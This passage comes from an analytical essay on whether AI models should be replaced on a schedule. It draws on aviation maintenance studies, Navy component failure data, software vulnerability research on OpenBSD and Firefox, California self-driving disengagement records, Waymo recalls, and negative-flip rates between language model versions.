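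On-condition replacement is preferred where possible because it lets each unit serve for nearly all of its useful life. Mechanics check the tread of a tyre and replace it when the tread gets too thin. If they went by the number of landings instead, they would remove tyres that were still good and miss those that wore out early. A warning sign is useful only if mechanics can define it exactly, detect it, and rely on a fairly consistent interval between the sign and the failure. Some signs are simple. In one type of engine, broken bolts get trapped inside a turbine seal, so a mechanic listens for rattling while someone slowly turns the fan. The engine can stay in service with up to three broken bolts, but with four or more it needs an internal inspection within 75 hours.

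An AI model would qualify for on-condition replacement if its scores on some test dropped well before it did serious harm, but an undetected flaw gives no such sign.

Airlines have another remedy, testing, for equipment that may have failed unnoticed. An engine's fire-warning system can stop working without any effect on a normal flight, so airlines test it before every flight. For less critical equipment, the interval between tests depends on how often it fails. In Nowlan and Heap's example, a device fails 0.5 times per 1,000 hours and mechanics test it every 500 hours. It is certain to work just after a test and has a 78% chance of still working just before the next one, so on average it will work about 89% of the times it is needed. More frequent tests raise that figure.

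This is probably the closest match in aviation to an undetected flaw in an AI model, and the remedy is to test the equipment regularly, without replacing it on a schedule. But the mechanic who tests a fire alarm knows what the alarm should do and how it might fail. A developer who writes new tests for a model every month will find some flaws but will still miss the kinds nobody has thought of.

### Safe-life limits

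Nowlan and Heap do accept replacement at a fixed age in one situation, when a part's failure would endanger people and there is no observable warning sign. They set a safe-life limit for such parts, which include turbine engine discs and the explosive devices in ejection seats, and discard them at that age even if they look perfect. Airlines accept the cost of throwing away good discs because a broken one could bring down an aircraft. People give much the same reason for retiring AI models, and someone who favours retirement dates could argue that a model used by millions of people is more like a turbine disc than a cabin compressor.

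The age limit for a disc comes from tests. The manufacturer runs samples in simulated service until they fail, then divides their average life by a large factor, sometimes three or four. The tests must show that no failures are likely before the limit. Tests can show this because simple parts of the same design tend to fail at similar ages, after a long period in which hardly any fail.

A model with an undetected flaw may be dangerous enough to justify a safe-life limit, and by definition nobody has seen a warning sign. But a safe-life limit also requires an initial period that tests have shown to be safe, and the model has none, because a flaw present in the weights at release can do harm on the first day.

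Other dangers build up during use, including corrupted memories and the change of motivations that Redwood Research worries about. A developer could in principle run copies of a model through many months' worth of simulated work, see how long they stay safe, and retire the version after a third of that time. The simulation would have to resemble real use closely, and Nowlan and Heap warn that the match is never perfect even for aircraft parts. Still, a retirement date set this way would be based on evidence, unlike one chosen for convenience.

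### Later studies and the Navy's submarines

Other studies found similar patterns in different proportions. Reliable's *The Six Failure Patterns*, a guide for maintenance staff, reports that NASA compared United's results with a Swedish study from 1973 and a US Navy study from 1982. Across the three studies, between 77% and 92% of failures were random, and the rest were related to age. The guide cautions against treating United's percentages as averages for other industries.

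Allen's office later plotted failure rates for 52 types of submarine component, including hatches, pumps and torpedo tubes. Allen reports that after their early years, 71% of the types failed at random, 17% failed steadily more often with age, and 12% had a clear wear-out age. In total, 29% showed some kind of ageing, compared with 11% at United. Allen mentions corrosion at sea as a partial explanation for the large share of wear-out in the Navy's 1982 study, and this may apply here too.

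The random group can include parts that age slowly. Allen counted a component as ageing only if its yearly failure rate rose by more than 0.3 percentage points a year. At that pace, a failure rate would take 33 years to rise from 10% to 20%. Because of such results, the Navy cancelled many scheduled overhauls. It had been replacing the hydraulic cylinders in the torpedo tubes of its Trident submarines every 160 months, and it expected to save $2.3 million by stopping. Allen cautions that these findings hold only for the ages the Navy has observed. This caution applies even more to large language models, which people have used widely for only a few years.

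Only 8% of the submarine components had infant mortality. The Navy tests its vessels and runs in their equipment before they enter service, and the failure records begin after these trials. Allen thinks the early failures probably happened during the trials. If so, burn-in kept most of them away from crews in regular service. The type of equipment may also have mattered, since most of the sample was mechanical and the components that failed early were mostly electrical.

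A component's failure pattern can also depend on which repairs reset its age to zero. One device had a rubber bladder that began to fail much more often at 133 months. This sudden rise was visible when Allen's office reset the device's age at some unplanned repairs as well as at planned overhauls. When the office reset it only at planned overhauls, the device seemed to get gradually worse. Anyone plotting an AI model's failures against its age would similarly have to decide whether patches to its filters and instructions reset that age.

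### An overhauled part and a new design

An overhauled part is not always as good as a new one. The Navy found that a type of air dehydrator failed more often as it aged, and it considered overhauling the units. According to Allen, an engineer then compared previously overhauled dehydrators with new ones and found that another overhaul would bring little improvement. Early failures after an overhaul can come from mistakes in taking the part apart and reassembling it, which may affect only some units.

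A new version of an AI model is a new design with no such variation between copies, so it is more like a new type of aircraft in its first years than a freshly overhauled pump. The percentages for the six patterns describe how individual units fail as they age, so they don't measure how a new design fails in its first years.

Nowlan and Heap write that any new equipment can fail in ways its designers did not foresee. After a serious failure of this kind, engineers devise an inspection to catch further cases, redesign the part and fit the new version throughout the fleet. They drop the inspection once the new version has proved reliable. Nowlan and Heap call such improvements routine in the early years of any complex equipment. In 1975 about half the repair work on United's Boeing 747s was on their engines, which were still undergoing intensive development, and Nowlan and Heap expected the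 amount of repair work to fall substantially as redesigned parts came in.

This supports the idea that a new design has more trouble at first than it does later, though Nowlan and Heap give no failure curve for it. It also shows how the improvement can survive replacement, since the rest of the aircraft stayed the same when United fitted a redesigned part and kept the benefit of earlier fixes. An airline that switched to an entirely new type of aircraft would keep the general lessons but would have new faults to find. A new version of an AI model can differ from its predecessor slightly or in almost every respect. The smaller the change, the more of the earlier improvement one would expect the new version to keep.

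## Old and new versions of ordinary software

Software shows how age affects something that, unlike an aircraft part, does not wear and can be copied exactly. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe software failures as deterministic. The same inputs to the same program always give the same result, and the program suffers no fatigue or other degradation. As with fixed model weights, any rise in an unchanged program's failure rate must come from its surroundings, the people who use or attack it, or the data it has accumulated.

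### A spike at every upgrade

*The Probabilistic Bounds on the Feasibility of the Defect Prediction Models* (Sharma and Sadam, 2023) describes the bathtub curve as engineers have revised it for software, with three regions. At first the failure rate is high, and it falls as users run into defects and developers remove them. During the upgrade period that follows, the rate jumps or dips with each upgrade, which may remove failures, though a single bug fix may also cause several new ones. Finally the developers stop adding features, and the rate stays low and roughly constant for as long as anyone uses the program.

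The revised curve has no wear-out phase. If it is right, the objection to scheduled replacement applies to software almost without qualification, because upgrades risk new failures and there is no later rise in the failure rate for them to prevent.

Most of the curve, however, is not based on measurements. Sharma and Sadam take it from earlier work by Mary Hartz and colleagues and present it as typical, without failure data. Shchurov (2015), in *Industrial Computing Systems*, builds the same idea into a model of factory control systems. Shchurov assumes that a minor update acts as a temporary stress and that a new release starts another burn-in period. Shchurov also assumes that systems near the end of their lives run "stable" releases, whose failures are so rare that the model can ignore them.

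*Stabilize Software Upgrades in Critical Systems*, a 2014 article in the trade magazine *Electronic Design*, says software is least stable during and just after an upgrade. Unlike the revised curve, the article's version rises at the end, which it attributes to changes in the program's environment. It also says most errors after an upgrade are easy to spot, such as a phone company overbilling a customer by several million dollars rather than a few cents. Somebody will correct a bill like that within days, but an overcharge of a few cents could last until the next upgrade or longer.

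Feldt (2013), in *Do System Test Cases Grow Old?*, measured a falling failure rate at the telecoms company Ericsson. Its developers were working on a program of more than a million lines and kept rerunning the same automatic tests, often nightly. The main dataset covers 1,040 tests and about 421,000 runs. On average, tests failed in 11.0% of runs in their first year, 4.7% in their second, 1.3% in their third and 0.3% in their fourth. In a second set of 580 tests, the rate fell from 4.1% to 0.1%. Neither set showed a later rise.

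These failures happened during development, so they don't show what users experienced. Age here means the age of the test, or roughly of the feature it checks, not of a version of the program. Failures kept falling across new builds, even though the developers were changing the code throughout. This is carry-over, and it happens because most of the code stays the same from one build to the next, and a developer who breaks an old feature can find out the following morning. Retraining a language model can shift any of its weights, so there is less reason to expect the cases it used to get right to stay right (those that don't are called negative flips).

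### Old flaws in OpenBSD

OpenBSD is a free operating system whose developers have long put security first. They release a new version about every six months, and the system is a rare example of scheduled replacement with a public record of what went wrong. Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* (2006) used that record to examine whether OpenBSD's security improved with age.

They collected 140 vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker might exploit) that became known between May 1998 and November 2005, a period that covers fifteen versions. For each flaw, they searched the archived source code by hand to find the version that introduced it, and recorded when someone reported or repaired it.

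Of the 140 vulnerabilities, 87 (62%) were already present in the first of the fifteen versions. Since 61% of the lines in the last version had not changed since the first, the oldest code was not noticeably worse than the rest. Half of the old flaws that people found took more than 2.6 years to surface, and the true median must be longer, because some flaws were still undiscovered when the study ended.

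In the earlier example of hidden flaws whose harm accelerates, replacing the model every year caused less harm than keeping it if the flaw took more than about 16 months to discover. Many of OpenBSD's flaws stayed hidden longer than that, but new versions still had them because they contained the same code. Replacing an AI model on a schedule would help just as little if its successor inherited the flaw, which seems more likely when developers start from the same base weights or training data. A model trained from scratch on different data is more likely to be free of the flaw, but also more likely to have new ones.

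People found the old flaws less often as the years passed. Ozment and Schechter counted 58 reports in the first half of the study and 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop. They also fitted a reliability growth model, which estimates how quickly faults run out as people find and remove them. From it, they estimated that the rate of discovery fell from one old flaw every 20 days to one every 42, and that about a third of the old flaws remained unfound after seven and a half years. Of the seven such models they tried, only this one fitted the data acceptably.

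Their result contradicted *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, in which Rescorla could not rule out that people find vulnerabilities in a given program at a constant rate for years. According to Ozment and Schechter, Rescorla saw no clear decline in that rate for three of four operating systems, but he relied on a database that did not reliably record when each flaw first appeared.

Ozment and Schechter could not measure how hard people were looking, so fewer reports might mean fewer flaws or less searching. A finding by Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, supports this concern. For the web browser maker Mozilla and the server program Tomcat, the number of people contributing security fixes changed in proportion to the number of fixes. Counts of discovered flaws therefore need to be adjusted for the effort people put into searching, which hardly anyone records.

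Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 and added 1,630 vulnerabilities in Mozilla's Firefox browser. In both programs the number of vulnerabilities per million lines generally fell from release to release, but in newly written code it kept fluctuating. The improvement therefore came mostly from repairs to code carried over from earlier versions. Shi and colleagues caution that the latest releases may look better than they are, because there has been less time to find their flaws.

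Firefox had a new release every six weeks, and half of its vulnerabilities lasted more than 308 days, or about seven releases. Over the first nine years of data for each program, it also had almost ten times as many vulnerabilities per line as OpenBSD. A browser and an operating system differ in too many other ways to attribute that gap to Firefox's faster schedule. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of Firefox with and without rapid releases, which found that the faster schedule did not necessarily cause more vulnerabilities. So frequent replacement need not make software less secure if the software keeps most of its code.

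### The quiet period after a release

The OpenBSD counts don't show a burst of discoveries just after a release. The fourteen later versions introduced 53 of the 140 vulnerabilities. Of these, 8 were found in the first six months after the release that introduced them, 7 in the next six months, 7 in the six after that, and 10 in the last six months of the second year. Only eleven of the fourteen versions were old enough to contribute to the last figure, so the rate per version rose, if anything. The numbers are small, but an early peak like that of ordinary bugs should have been visible.

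Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010), in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, found a similar delay in a much larger sample of 700 releases of 38 widely used programs, including Windows, several browsers and common server software. For each release they measured the time until someone publicly disclosed the first exploitable vulnerability, which they call the honeymoon, and the time from the first disclosure to the second. The honeymoon was the longer of the two in 431 releases (62%). Its median length was 110 days, and the median ratio of the honeymoon to the second period was 1.54, or 1.8 for major releases.

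If people found vulnerabilities at random and at a constant rate, the first wait would be longer than the second in about half of all releases, and the median ratio would be about 1. If the rate started high and then fell, the first wait would be shorter more often than not. The first wait was longer in 62% of releases, which suggests that the rate rises at first. The effect is moderate and uneven, with a share of 71% for releases from 2002 and only 49% for those from 2004. The 700 releases are also not independent, since one discovery can end the quiet period of several versions at once.

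In 77% of cases, the first vulnerability found in a new release also affected earlier versions, where nobody had reported it. That makes it hard to argue that attackers were finding the easy mistakes in new code. When the first vulnerability was new to the release, the ratio of the waits was almost twice as high. Clark and colleagues conclude that familiarity with a program matters more at this stage than the quality of its code.

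Their figures for Windows show the same pattern in an old version. People found 28 vulnerabilities in Windows XP in its first year. Six years later, in the first year of its successor, Vista, they found 119 in XP and 66 in Vista. Far more people had studied XP's original code by then, though the code itself had not decayed. A customer choosing between the two that year would have found fewer known vulnerabilities in Vista, even though Vista's first year was worse than XP's.

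The quiet period and the long decline in OpenBSD can both be real, because discoveries may speed up while attackers learn a program and slow down years later as the flaws run out. Reports of OpenBSD's oldest flaws peaked at 24 in about the third year of the study, after 16 in the first year and 11 in the second. But the code containing those flaws was already in use before 1998, so the peak doesn't show when a quiet period ended.

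### Accidental faults and deliberate attacks

An accidental fault causes a failure when somebody happens to use the program in a way that triggers it. Millions of users will run into the common faults within days, and developers can then fix them, leaving the rare ones. Clark and colleagues report that studies consistently find that ordinary bugs are discovered fastest immediately after release. But an attacker deliberately searches for inputs that almost nobody would try, and gets better at finding them with practice.

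Clark and colleagues suggest three reasons why a second vulnerability tends to follow quickly after the first. The second may resemble the first, the tools that found the first may help to find it, or news of the first may attract other attackers. In all three cases, the danger grows from the first discovery rather than from the release date. A retirement date set in advance is poorly matched to this danger, because one version might go three years before anyone finds a vulnerability while another needs attention in its second week.

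Still, attackers' growing familiarity with a program is a form of wear-out, and it is the best support in the software record for replacing versions that seem to work well. How much replacement helps depends on how different the new version is. If it closely resembles the old one, it keeps the old repairs, but attackers can still use most of what they have learned. A very different version makes attackers start again, but it also exposes users to a new set of accidental faults. Code carried over from the old version therefore makes the new one more reliable but tends to shorten its quiet period. Clark and colleagues count this as an argument against reusing code, and suggest that deliberately making copies of a program differ from one another might give old software a second honeymoon. That would remove some of the attackers' advantage without a change of version.

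Attackers sometimes don't have to learn anything new. About 21% of the inherited vulnerabilities were already public when the new version came out. Taking these into account, Clark and colleagues put the median first wait at 83 days and the median ratio at 1.0, which is what a constant rate would give. The case that includes already public vulnerabilities may be more relevant to AI models, because anyone who has kept prompts that worked on the old model can try them all on the new one the day it is released.

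The 110-day figure comes from programs released between 1999 and 2007, and there is no good reason to expect the same delay for a model that people can probe by typing to it. To make a comparable measurement for AI, researchers would need the dates of the first and second successful attacks on each version, the hours people spent on them, and whether each attack had already worked on the previous version. Without the hours, a model that a thousand volunteers break on its first day could look weaker than one that a single researcher breaks in its third month, though it may well be stronger.

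### Restarting a program instead of replacing it

Software does seem to age in one way. Feldt describes software aging as the observation that a program tends to fail more often the longer it has been running. For example, a program may reserve some memory for each request and fail to release part of it. After a few weeks it runs short of memory, slows down and crashes. The version is the same, but the running copy has accumulated unreleased memory. This is compatible with the National Academies' point about identical inputs, because the unreleased memory is in effect part of the input.

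The fix is to restart the program. Engineers have called planned restarts "rejuvenation" since the mid-1990s, and Feldt notes that they decide when one is due by watching signs such as memory use and response times. A restart runs the same code again, so users keep a version whose early faults people have already found.

An AI agent with a long memory also accumulates old notes, summaries and files, and the software around it feeds some of them back to the model with each new request. Clearing them, like restarting a program, avoids the early faults of a new version because the model isn't replaced.

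The running example from the earlier calculations illustrates the possible benefit. Without resets, the best schedule was to replace the model every 20 months, which gave 0.90 incidents a month. Suppose three quarters of the wear-out comes from the agent's memory, and the operator clears the memory every month at no cost. The remaining wear-out is so slow that the best replacement interval doubles to 40 months, and the long-run rate falls to about 0.71 incidents a month.

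Clearing an agent's memory can also cause failures, though. The data an ordinary program leaves in memory is mostly useless, but an agent's notes may include a client's preferences or a warning about a past mistake. Those notes may be part of the reason its failures fall over time, in which case wiping them would bring some early failures back. If each reset causes 0.3 extra incidents, clearing the memory about every six months works best, and the long-run rate is 0.79. That is still better than replacement alone, but the advantage disappears if resets are disruptive enough or if little of the wear-out comes from memory.

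An operator could make a reset less disruptive by keeping the entries that a person has checked, or by restoring a copy of the memory saved before the trouble began. Both require someone to tell good entries from bad ones. A planted instruction can look like an ordinary note, and operators have no measure of corrupted notes as they do of memory use. Without one, the operator would have to clear the memory on a fixed schedule. The case for fixed dates is much stronger here than it is for whole models, because a reset is less disruptive and puts no untested weights into service.

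A reset might also undo some of the changes in motivation that worry Redwood Research. If the weights have not changed since release, whatever altered the agent's behaviour must be stored elsewhere, such as in its notes, shared documents or messages from other agents. The operator would have to clear all of these, since an agent could pick the change up again from any that remained. A reset would not fix flaws in the weights or remove attackers' knowledge of them.

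## Autonomous test cars in California

California's tests of self-driving cars have produced one of the few public records that show both AI systems' failures and how much the systems were used. Since 2014, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles has let companies test these cars on public roads with a person in the driver's seat. In return, the companies report each car's monthly mileage and every disengagement. A disengagement occurs when a car leaves autonomous mode because the system or the driver decides that a person should take over, whether or not there is a crash.

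Disengagement counts mean little without the number of miles driven. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, drove 352,000 miles in 2017 and 1.26 million in 2018, according to 9to5Google. It had one disengagement per 5,595 miles in 2017 and one per 11,017 in 2018. The count therefore rose from about 63 to about 114, while the rate fell by about half.

### Four companies from 2017 to 2019

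Pan and colleagues analysed 479 disengagements by Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox between December 2017, when companies began reporting exact dates, and November 2019. The data come from a public collection that *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) describes. For each company, the model takes the expected number of disengagements in month t to be

miles driven × exp(a + b·t)

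where a sets the starting rate and b is the trend. If b is negative, disengagements per mile fall by a constant percentage each month.

The model starts from a Poisson distribution, in which events arrive independently and the variance of a monthly count equals its mean. Real counts often vary more than that, which is called overdispersion and can make a trend look more certain than it is. To measure it, Pan and colleagues squared the difference between each month's actual and predicted count, divided it by the prediction, and averaged the results with an adjustment for the number of fitted parameters. A Poisson process gives about 1. Cruise and Zoox were close to this, at 1.09 and 1.12, but Waymo's figure was 2.03 and Pony AI's was 2.99. To account for the extra variation, Pan and colleagues multiplied each standard error by the square root of the company's figure.

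| Company | Disengagements | Miles | Per 1,000 miles | Change in rate per month (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 2,710,000 | 0.083 | −2% (−5% to +1%) |
| Cruise | 154 | 1,279,000 | 0.120 | −7% (−9% to −5%) |
| Pony AI | 43 | 191,000 | 0.225 | −14% (−20% to −6%) |
| Zoox | 58 | 98,000 | 0.593 | +1% (−4% to +5%) |

*The ranges are calculated from the slopes and corrected standard errors that Pan and colleagues report.*

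Cruise and Pony AI clearly improved. Cruise's rate fell by 7% a month, or about 80% over the two years. Waymo's trend was 1.9 standard errors below zero before the correction and 1.3 after it, so Pan and colleagues recommend that Waymo keep monitoring rather than report progress. Zoox's trend was flat, but its cars drove so little that the data can't rule out its rate having halved or tripled.

Waymo had already made most of its progress. Its disengagement rate fell from 0.80 per 1,000 miles in 2015 to 0.20 in 2016, according to Automotive Fleet, and it halved between 2017 and 2018, at the start of the study period. Cruise's rate had fallen even more steeply, from 28.36 per 1,000 miles in 2016 to 0.80 in 2017, according to Shift Magazine (2018).

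*Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021; published in a journal in 2022 with Min as first author) is an earlier analysis of the same events that modelled each car separately. In it, Waymo's disengagement rate falls from about 0.1 to 0.05 per 1,000 miles, Cruise's from 0.2 to 0.05 and Pony AI's from 10 to 0.1, while Zoox's stays at about 0.6. Pony AI's starting figure is based on little data, because all its disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars that drove about ten miles a day. Waymo's decline is also less certain than it sounds. The best-fitting standard curve, calculated from its published parameters, rises for about eight months before it falls, but a curve that only falls fits nearly as well.

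Hong, Min and colleagues also tested whether some cars in a fleet were more prone to disengage than others, and found no sign of it. The improvement therefore probably did not come from weak cars dropping out, as it can in a batch of computer chips.

### How often the software changed

The evidence on how often companies updated their cars is patchy, and most of it comes from the companies themselves. VentureBeat reported in November 2019 that Cruise aimed to update its control policy, the "driver" part of the software, more than twice a week. Cruise may not have met that goal. Its chief executive told investors that the company had cut the time between major software updates by 98% over four years, according to CREtech's *GM's Cruise now has 1,800 employees working on self-driving cars*.

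*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) refers to repeated software upgrades, each of which needs its own decision that the system is ready. *Waymo self driving ride hail fleet management*, an account by techyes that seems to date from 2018, describes engineers sending new software to Waymo's Phoenix cars throughout the day. This source is weak, and Phoenix isn't in California. Still, even a company that updated its cars only once a month would have gone through two dozen versions during the study.

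### Did the improvement pass to new versions?

The second premise of the objection to scheduled replacement is that a new version does not inherit the fall in its predecessor's failure rate. If that were wholly true of these cars, each new version would have gone back to the same high starting rate, and Cruise's more frequent updates would have raised its average rate. Instead, the average rate fell steeply. So at least for Cruise, new versions very probably kept some of the earlier improvement.

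The size of any early excess is also limited. If Cruise had made two updates a week throughout the study, it would have had about 208 versions, each of which drove about 6,100 miles and had 0.74 disengagements on average. The average version could therefore have caused at most 0.74 early disengagements, even if every disengagement in the record was early.

One likely reason is that the companies kept what they learned outside the cars' software. Waymo could turn each disengagement into hundreds or even thousands of simulated scenarios by varying details such as the speed and position of other road users, Automotive Fleet reports. By 2022 it was running each candidate release through simulated collision scenarios, according to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022). Cruise also relied on simulation, because driving 100,000 or a million miles after every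 release would have taken too long, according to VentureBeat. Tests like these can be run on any later version, so they could account for the carry-over.

The data can't prove this, because they don't record which version was driving. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) lists the nine columns in a later set of California reports, which include the date, the type of road, who took over and why, but not the software version. Monthly totals would hide a sawtooth pattern in which each version starts badly, improves within days and is then replaced by the next. If the peaks and troughs both fell by 7% a month, the totals would look just like Cruise's. At two updates a week, a 7% monthly fall means that each version is only about 0.8% better than the one before. A new version could easily be 20% worse than its predecessor for its first day without this showing in the record.

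The rate could also have fallen for reasons unrelated to the software. The data leave out the cars' speed and surroundings, so a company that moved its tests to easier roads would seem to improve. But The Robot Report quotes Waymo as saying that it looks for places that challenge its cars, which would make its progress look smaller. Safety drivers may also have become slower to take over as they came to trust the cars. Pan and colleagues note that disengagement counts miss any dangerous behaviour that nobody interrupts.

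An update to a car can change one part, such as how it predicts what pedestrians will do, without changing the maps or the braking rules. These results are therefore a better guide to small updates of an AI product than to a switch to a newly trained model.

### A fault from one release

Driverless cars have nobody on board to take over, so the more recent evidence comes from crashes, traffic citations and recalls. A software recall can be a formal report to the regulator about a fault the company has already fixed with an update, so it does not necessarily take a car off the road.

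One such recall involved driverless software that Waymo released on 20 August 2025, which had a new way of predicting what other road users would do. Waymo's cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software could wrongly classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and make it drive on while the bus's stop arm was still out. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, this behaviour appeared only with the August release, which makes it a negative flip.

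Waymo installed the release widely in mid-September, and the first known event followed on 22 September. In October its engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. On 30 October the company decided to issue a fix outside its normal release schedule, and it updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It filed the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions.

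The first known event came 33 days after the release but only about a week after most cars had received it, so the version had still had little use on the road. This is the kind of early failure the objection predicts, and Waymo's readiness checks had not prevented it. A fleet still running the July software would have avoided the fault. But Waymo fixed the fault with another new version, which also changed other behaviour around school buses.

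It is unclear how much the failure rate rose. Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025). The release arrived just as school buses were returning to the roads after the summer, so some increase in illegal passes was likely anyway. Separating the effect of the release from that of the school calendar would require knowing how many stopped school buses the cars met before and after the release. However, the cause that Waymo's engineers found makes it hard to attribute the whole increase to the calendar.

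Waymo took 44 days from the first known event to begin installing the fix. It began updating its fleet only nine days after two incidents in Phoenix on 11 December 2023 that caused minor vehicle damage, according to its *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024). Such damage is easy to notice, but a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone may go unreported unless a camera or a police officer sees it.

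Waymo also reported, on 1 May 2026, that its cars might slow down and then drive into standing water (NHTSA, 2026). The recall report covers 3,791 vehicles and software dating from 17 March 2022 until Waymo changed its operations on 20 April 2026. If the fault was there throughout, four years of new versions failed to remove a flaw that nobody had noticed, much as new releases of OpenBSD kept unnoticed flaws in code they inherited. Regular replacement also introduced the school bus fault.

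### Miles and versions in the same record

In June 2026 Waymo reported its third recall in about six months, for cars that might enter closed freeway construction zones (NHTSA, 2026). The number of recalls could rise even if the failure rate fell, because the cars were covering more miles. Their total grew from about 10 million miles by the end of 2018 (Waymo, 2019) to more than 100 million by July 2025 (GovTech).

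A researcher needs the miles driven and the software version in the same record to find out whether new versions fail more at first, but California's reports omit the version and the recall reports omit the miles. Salako and Muhammad make a similar case for detailed records in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026). They show that when a log records a failure but not its type, even a deliberately cautious analysis can make software look safer than it is. In their example of a good log, each entry includes the software version, the driving conditions and whether a wrong decision was a false alarm or a missed danger.

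Failure records for other AI systems are even poorer. The AI Incident Database takes its cases mainly from news reports. Hong, Lian and colleagues examined 72 of its cases that involved reliability and found that 29 included deaths or injuries. Because newspapers rarely cover harmless failures, this does not mean that 40% of AI failures hurt someone. Pan and colleagues say that a registry of incidents involving AI agents is useful for finding similar cases but cannot give failure rates. They call for a public record that links each failure to its severity, the software version and the amount of use, which for an agent might be hours of work or calls to software tools.

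Researchers might learn little about a single version even from a perfect record. If the settled failure rate is well known, they need roughly ten early failures to tell a doubled rate from chance. A Cruise version that lasted half a week would have had about one failure. Researchers would have to combine many versions by age, adding up the failures and miles from each version's first day, then from its second, and so on. This would show an early excess if there was one, but not which versions caused it.

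Some statistical methods let a company count part of an old version's safe operation as evidence for the new one. Salako and Muhammad cite one that assumes the change was an improvement. That assumption was wrong for Waymo's August 2025 release, at least around school buses. A company could check the assumption with failure rates for each version.

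## Language models upgraded and language models left in place

The school bus fault at Waymo was a single negative flip. Researchers have counted thousands in language models by giving an old version and its successor the same questions. Others have measured how a model performs on increasingly recent material when it isn't replaced. These studies come closest to measuring the harm of replacing a model and the harm of keeping it.

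### Better on average, worse for some users

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, described negative flips in programs that classify images, and argued that consistency between versions can matter as much in practice as overall error. The negative flip rate is the share of the old version's right answers that the new version gets wrong:

negative flip rate = (right before and wrong after) / (right before)

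Suppose a provider tests both versions on 1,000 questions and sorts the results into the four groups that *RAGFlip* (Irankhah and Arif, 2026) uses to compare search software.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 630 preserved | 70 broken |
| Old version wrong | 120 fixed | 180 still wrong |

*Invented numbers.*

Accuracy rises from 70% to 75%, but the new version gets 70 of the 700 questions wrong that the old one got right, a negative flip rate of 10%. If the flips are spread evenly, someone who relies on 20 of the old version's correct answers has an 88% chance of losing at least one. The flips may instead be concentrated in one subject. Suppose 50 of the questions concern drug doses, and the old version got 45 of them right but the new one gets 30. A clinic that uses the model only for doses would be much worse off after the upgrade, even though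 overall accuracy rose.

Replacing a model changes which questions are answered correctly, and this can cause early failures even when the new model is better, because people adapt to the old one. Someone who has learned the old model's weak points asks only the 700 questions it gets right. The new model gets 70 of those wrong, so that person's error rate rises from zero to 10% on the day of the switch. It falls again if they discover the 70 wrong answers and stop trusting them, but they may never try the 120 questions that only the new model gets right.

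### Five upgrades on six tests

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared six pairs of models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. The models are publicly downloadable and small by current standards, at seven to nine billion parameters. Each model answered every question once. Sheng and Lu treat the Llama 2 to Llama 3 pair as a special case because Llama 2 answered few questions correctly, which left little room for regression. They give these rates for the other five pairs.

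| Test | Qwen 2.5→3 | Llama 3→3.1 | Mistral 0.2→0.3 | Qwen 2→2.5 | Gemma 1.1→2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 29.3% (+2.1) | 29.1% (−0.6) | 28.3% (+1.8) | 27.4% (+8.2) | 24.7% (+14.2) |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 41.5% (+4.5) | 29.4% (+1.1) | 30.2% (+1.3) | 44.9% (+2.5) | 47.2% (+7.6) |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 2.6% (+3.1) | 8.1% (+4.8) | 23.6% (+12.7) | 4.2% (+9.2) | 4.9% (+35.6) |
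| MATH (competition maths) | 5.2% (+7.5) | 20.0% (+23.6) | 55.2% (+1.8) | 6.1% (+19.6) | 17.7% (+32.0) |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.0% (+1.2) | 19.8% (+6.1) | 23.3% (+13.0) | 10.4% (+6.1) | 25.4% (+18.3) |
| MBPP (programming) | 13.5% (+2.8) | 10.1% (+2.2) | 14.0% (+9.4) | 11.7% (+8.5) | 12.9% (+15.0) |

*Negative flip rates, with the change in accuracy in percentage points in brackets.*

Accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 comparisons, and flips occurred in all 30. On MMLU-Pro, for example, Qwen 2.5 missed 274 of the 999 questions that Qwen 2 had answered correctly, and correctly answered 520 that Qwen 2 had missed.

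Some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses. The models did little better than chance on GPQA, and two models guessing at random among its four options would show a flip rate of 75%. Flips were much rarer where the old model was already good. Qwen 2.5 solved about nine in ten of the GSM8K problems, and its successor got only 2.6% of those wrong. The far stronger models of 2026 probably have flip rates near the low end of the table on tasks they handle well, but Sheng and Lu didn't test any of them.

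They also looked for a signal that would show which answers an upgrade would break. On multiple-choice questions, the best signal was the new model's confidence. When a flip and a preserved answer were picked at random from MMLU-Pro, the flip had the lower confidence 82% to 85% of the time. That calculation requires knowing which old answers were right. Without that knowledge, the figure drops to between 59% and 63%. On programming and the harder maths, measuring how far the update had shifted the model's word probabilities helped more often. No signal was best for every task or upgrade, and combining them rarely helped.

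A provider could use such a signal to send the riskiest requests back to the old version. Sheng and Lu tried this with 10% of requests in three cases. In one, it repaired 29% of the flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. In the other two, it brought no clear gain, because the old version failed on some requests that the new one would have handled. The method also requires the provider to keep the old version running.

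### Flips that repeat and flips that don't

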